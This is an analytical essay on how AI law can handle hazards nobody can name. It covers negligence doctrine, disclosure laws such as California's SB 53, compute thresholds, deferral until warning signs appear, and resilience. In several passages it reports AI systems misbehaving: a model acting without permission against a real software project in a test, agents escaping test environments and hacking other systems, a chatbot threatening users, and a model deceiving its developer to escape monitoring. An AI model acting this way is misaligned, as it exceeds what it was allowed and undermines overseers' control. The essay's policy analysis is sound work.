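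*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends probabilities, arguing that they make forecasters accountable because others can track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts about AI progress, but if they are right about rare events, success with those forecasts would not show who is right about extinction.

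Tokson shows that the estimates have some basis but does not make them precise. The precision officials need depends on what they want to do. In the invented payoff table from the earlier explanation of maximin, restriction was worthwhile above a 4.8% chance of catastrophe, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates runs from below that figure to above it. A safeguard that imposed little burden would be worthwhile at a much lower probability, and the experts' disagreement might then not matter.

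Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides, which is a fair point. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies would raise it.

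### An old list and the events of 2026

How many of AI's dangers nobody can name is partly a factual question, and old predictions offer a way to examine it. In paragraph 85 of its 2023 paper on future risks, the UK government listed eight likely categories:

- AI gives malicious people new capabilities.
- Well-meaning people misapply it.
- A model performs badly at its intended job, for example by making biased decisions.
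- AI systems interact with one another and produce unintended outcomes.
- AI interacts harmfully with society, politics or the economy.
- People lose control of an autonomous model, which then takes harmful actions.
- People come to depend on AI and cannot undo their dependence.
- Public concern prevents people from enjoying AI's benefits.

Three years later, on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's own defences, which lets AI agents carry out attacks. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

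The first category refers to new capabilities, and the NCSC found that the tools gave a typical attacker none, so the match is weaker than it looks. The weaknesses were old, as the title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* indicates. Only the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. The British officials of 2023 were more accurate in forecasting that existing risks, including cyberattacks, would grow more severe. Their scenario about open-source agents also placed a surge in AI-based cyberattacks in the late 2020s.

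The timing was hard to judge even close to the event. When the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, officials said experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws in step with the growing number discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected a rise in the coming months. Three weeks later, the agency said the rise had begun in September.

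The other event concerns loss of control. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described a model that had acted without permission against a real software project during a test, without causing real-world harm. The sixth category covers this kind of behaviour but does not specify a date, setting or route.

In both cases, officials had foreseen the kind of harm but not the particulars. That is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because almost any harm would fit a list that includes "interacts harmfully with society, politics or the economy". A similar list for refrigerants in 1930 might have included "unintended effects on the surroundings". The damage to the ozone layer would have fitted that entry, but it would not have led any chemist to study the stratosphere.

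A better test is whether somebody could have acted on the category beforehand. An official in 2023 who expected more and faster cyberattacks of familiar kinds could have required organisations to fix known flaws, and checked whether they had, without predicting which software the attackers would use. The loss-of-control category is less useful in practice, because the precautions depend more on where the model is running and what it can reach. Two events cannot validate the whole list, but they show that people can sometimes name a hazard well enough to write a rule while knowing very little about how it will happen.

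### The level of description in negligence law

Judges have long argued about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Under American negligence law, someone who injures another person by failing to take reasonable care must pay damages, but generally only for foreseeable injuries. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) asks how courts should apply this rule when an autonomous AI agent, which carries out tasks with little or no human supervision, injures someone in a new way.

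Whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on how each side describes it, and both descriptions may be true. The injured person's lawyer will describe the risk generally, saying that an agent like this might hurt someone. The developer's lawyer will recount the exact chain of events and argue that nobody could have predicted it.

Courts describe a hazard in different levels of detail at different stages of a case. To decide whether a defendant acted carelessly, a jury looks at the general danger. If two friends drive home equally drunk and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, they are equally negligent, because both exposed others to the same range of dangers. The jury must also decide whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness, a question known as proximate cause. For this question it looks at what happened, and an unexpected type of injury or sequence of events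 can defeat the claim.

Before any of this, a judge has to decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care at all, and Abungu thinks injured people face the greatest obstacle at this stage. He describes three approaches. Courts in states such as Oregon effectively presume that harm was foreseeable. In Iowa and Nebraska they presume a duty but let strong policy reasons override it. In New York they examine the particular facts, so a claim may fail before a jury hears it. Abungu would keep the first approach and allow exceptions under the second only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. In states like New York, he would have judges treat a whole category as foreseeable: any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. (Misalignment means that the agent's behaviour conflicts with human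 intentions.)

He gives the example of a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under New York's approach, the developer could argue that the error arose from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Under Abungu's approach, the death is a personal injury from a malfunction, so the developer owed a duty of care. The jury would still decide whether the developer had tested the agent with reasonable care and whether the death was too remote.

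Abungu justifies the change by arguing that developers chose the unpredictability. They adopted complex neural networks because these perform better than simpler models that people can interpret, and they deliberately gave agents independence. Simpler models could not do most of what these agents do, so the developer's choice is often whether to release the agent at all. That is still a choice, and a company that profits from a machine because it acts unpredictably has a weak case for using that unpredictability as an excuse.

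Legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make anyone more careful, because nobody can take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case, that injured people need a remedy, and that developers might take general precautions such as using more transparent models. The last reply is the important one for legislators because it implies that a person can guard against a kind of harm without knowing how it will come about, though only some precautions work this way.

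Abungu's category is about as broad as the British list, but the breadth matters less in court. By the time a judge hears the case, the injury has happened and the evidence supplies the missing details. A legislator writing a rule in advance has no such evidence, so a description that is adequate for deciding compensation may be too vague for a company to work out what to build.

Howell's alternative is to rely more on legal remedies after harm has occurred, but a developer who can escape liability by calling an accident unforeseeable will escape it in just the cases that concern her. To work, these remedies would need something like Abungu's broad category, although Howell might resist it because she doubts that developers should bear all the risk.

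### Which rules the argument defeats

The specificity argument succeeds against rules that impose a particular ban, limit or design only because something unforeseen might happen. Suppose a government prohibited models above a certain size because large models might do something nobody has imagined. It could not explain why the limit was not twice as high or half as high, and no later event would show that it had chosen well. If the government had evidence that models above that size gave much more help with biological weapons, the argument would not defeat the same limit, because officials could test the evidence and move the limit. The limit might still be a bad rule, but its opponents would have to show that the danger was too improbable or the burden too great.

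For the same reason, the argument does not defeat rules for particular uses, liability for broad kinds of injury, or duties that officials can enforce whatever the hazard turns out to be. For example, an inspector can check whether a company reported a serious incident on time, even though nobody had foreseen it.

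## Rules that do not require the hazard to be named

A duty to report serious incidents applies whatever the incident is. So legislators who accept the specificity argument, that an unnamed hazard cannot justify a particular ban, still have several options. They can make companies produce evidence, choose which models to regulate by size, prepare to act when a sign of danger appears, or make society better at absorbing damage. Each option requires some knowledge, but less than a ban does.

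### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that thin evidence is a reason to pass some rules immediately. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of evidence may justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the label, because people use the label to find out what they are eating.

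They also think the existing evidence is skewed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers because the documents may later lose them a case. A long run without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. A government that waits for evidence may not get it if nobody has a motive to produce it.

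Casper and his co-authors list 15 measures that name no hazard, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection and incident reports. They answer the complaint that these measures are a burden by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. This answer is weaker for smaller companies, which may have made no such promises. Others fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that disclosure is working as intended if legislators are persuaded to go further by what they learn.

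Most of these duties only require a company to pass on what it already knows, but the history of chlorofluorocarbons suggests that routine evidence can sometimes help to reveal an unknown unknown. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of these gases in the air over the Atlantic. He thought it was harmless and was interested in using it to trace air movements. His measurements led Sherwood Rowland to ask where the gas ended up, and so to the discovery that it damaged the ozone layer. Lovelock's data would not have helped to reveal the hazard if Rowland had not asked a new question about them.

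California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns several of the 15 measures into law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits from 2028.

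Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by having companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, which officials then check. They think California still has to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law's wording supports this concern. Most of the critical safety incidents it defines involve death, injury or very large losses, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts as one. An unfamiliar hazard may well show up first as a near miss, but the harmless attack on a software project that the UK's AI Security Institute described would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

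The law also limits which dangers the frameworks have to cover. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
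- With no meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This is a closed list. If a model caused a financial crash by giving thousands of traders the same bad advice, the losses might be large enough, but the way the model caused them would not be on the list.

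The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it names. They must always assess those four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on incidents and near misses, and decide which are systemic. The traders' crash would be on that list only if someone at the company thought of it.

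A search of this kind finds only what the searchers can imagine, and an inspector can confirm that a company searched but not that it searched well. The Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, the limit that Kolt and colleagues criticised. But a duty to search is one of the few duties that a legislator can direct at unknown unknowns.

Audits depend on what the auditor may see and publish. METR, a non-profit evaluator to which Anthropic had given unusual access, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and they can't search the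 redacted evidence for dangers that METR was not looking for.

### Compute thresholds

Most evidence-producing laws use a compute threshold, based on the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, which can do harm in more ways, including ways that nobody has listed.

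Casper and his co-authors accept that computation is a poor measure of danger. They still defend using it to trigger process rules because, if a harmless model is caught by mistake, the company only does some paperwork that regulators didn't really need. But that defense doesn't cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since the government receives no paperwork about them.

Mistakes of the second kind now look likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it is comparable with California's count. Someone replied that the largest Claude models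 may still have used more.

SB 53 probably still binds Anthropic, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, one model above the threshold. But the law requires a published report only for new frontier models, so it does not require one for a model below the threshold, however capable. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a more secretive company would not have to.

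A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 2 × 10^24 six years later, which is below both thresholds. The experiments used a ten-millionth of the computation in SB 53's threshold, so the gain for leading models could be quite different.

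A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also more small companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Legislators can also allow for corrections. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices the model.

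Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different proxy in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Such limits would account for more efficient pretraining, which a compute threshold misses, but not for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

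### Deferring a hazard until signs appear

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind start work on precautions against a risk if they can foresee how the capability behind it might arise from current methods. They do this even before the risk looks likely, because waiting to observe severe harm would be too dangerous. They defer other risks to future research. They prepare for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and defer new risks from systems far beyond that.

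Deferral depends on a premise the paper calls approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, the paper says, its approach would very likely have missed some major problem. With gradual progress, researchers can test the approach as capabilities improve and find the flaws in its assumptions. This partly addresses unknown unknowns, because it gives people a chance to notice a problem that nobody predicted.

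But Shah and his co-authors do not assume that progress will be slow, and a hypothetical example shows why speed matters. Suppose a harm becomes possible when AI reaches level 100 on some scale of capability, its first sign appears at level 60, and the safeguard takes 12 months to prepare.

| Progress | From sign to harm | Safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, 2 points a month | 20 months | 8 months early |
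| Gradual, 4 points a month | 10 months | 2 months late |
| Sudden, from 50 to 100 in one model | No time | 12 months late |

Deferral works when the time from sign to harm is longer than the time needed to notice the sign and respond. Progress is continuous in the first two cases, but only the first meets this condition. Even there, if people take three months to recognise the sign, the safeguard is ready only five months before the harm.

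Shah and his co-authors try to shorten the response time. They favour safeguards that developers can add quickly to existing systems, and they expect AI to take over more of the safety work if progress accelerates. That may help a company, but legislation takes longer. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its audits begin about a year and a half later.

### Fast progress and sudden progress

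Evidence up to December 2026 suggests that AI progress is fast and accelerating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. The first two rows of the table also differ by a doubling of speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models that reason before they answer.

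Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and forecasters with strong records underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Someone who had planned a safeguard around the low forecasts would have had less time than they expected.

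In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equaled roughly four months of progress and does not show a jump.

The most striking break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Even this is a change of speed, not a leap, and capabilities may not have sped up to match. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a break at that point, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

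*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If that is right, steady work can still produce an abrupt change, which is a problem for anyone who relies on gradual inputs to give gradual results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports another possibility, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

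Whether AI capability has jumped also depends on the measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so the same model can show a large gain on one test and a small gain on another. This should reduce confidence both in continuity and in any particular jump. Still, most of the evidence fits DeepMind's premise. The bigger threat to deferral is progress that is gradual but too fast, as in the second row of the table.

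Outsiders may also see the warning signs late. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A regulator who watches only released products has less time to respond.

### If-then commitments

Developers often turn deferral into an if-then commitment, promising to apply a specific safeguard once a specific sign of danger appears. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that some developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this ability by having novices simulate the main steps with and without the model and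 comparing their success rates.

Rules triggered by a warning sign or test result suit known unknowns, because the developer doesn't need to know how probable an attack is. They can't work for unknown unknowns, because nobody can choose a sign or design a test for a danger no one has thought of.

Some signs are less tied to a particular harm. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Crossing it would suggest that surprises of any kind may arrive sooner. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before gave the company's view, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the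 threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the company's research is going and the earlier document is about a single model.

Acting on a forecast is a sensible way to gain time when progress is fast. But it also lets the company decide when the sign has appeared, based partly on evidence that only it can see.

### Resilience

A society can also prepare for damage without predicting its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust estimates of extinction risk, make resilience central to their proposals in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work even when the technology improves quickly, and this would leave time to adapt.

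Narayanan and Kapoor would put many defences close to the point of harm. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can block a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to miss some incidents. Their measures for resilience include stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats.

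Resilience still requires some foresight about the kind of damage, though not about its cause. A hospital that can work on paper for two days can cope if a cyberattack, a faulty update or an AI failure that nobody has imagined stops its computers. Paper records would not have helped with a different kind of damage, such as damage to the ozone layer. Spare capacity also costs money, so someone has to decide how much harm to prepare for.

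The main objection to relying on recovery is that some harms are irreversible, such as extinction or the publication of model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that many disasters start small and that a resilient society would stop most of them from spreading. This is persuasive where harm grows slowly enough for people to react. But their argument about slow adoption applies better to hospitals and banks than to criminals, who do not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. In the autumn of 2026, British officials saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within about three months. Resilience is a good reason to worry less about surprises that society can recover from, but irreversible ones still have to be prevented.

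### Harm before release

Legislators can also foresee a hazard but not the setting in which it occurs. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The news site The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such testing. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

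The text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company could argue that it ran a laboratory test that went wrong, since it never intended the agent to reach anyone else's computers. The Commission could answer that the agent broke into real computers, and that signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to assess risks during development as well as after release. The hazard was foreseen, since loss of control is one of the four risks named in the Code. But the exemption seems to be based on the assumption that a model cannot do much harm to outsiders until its developer releases it.
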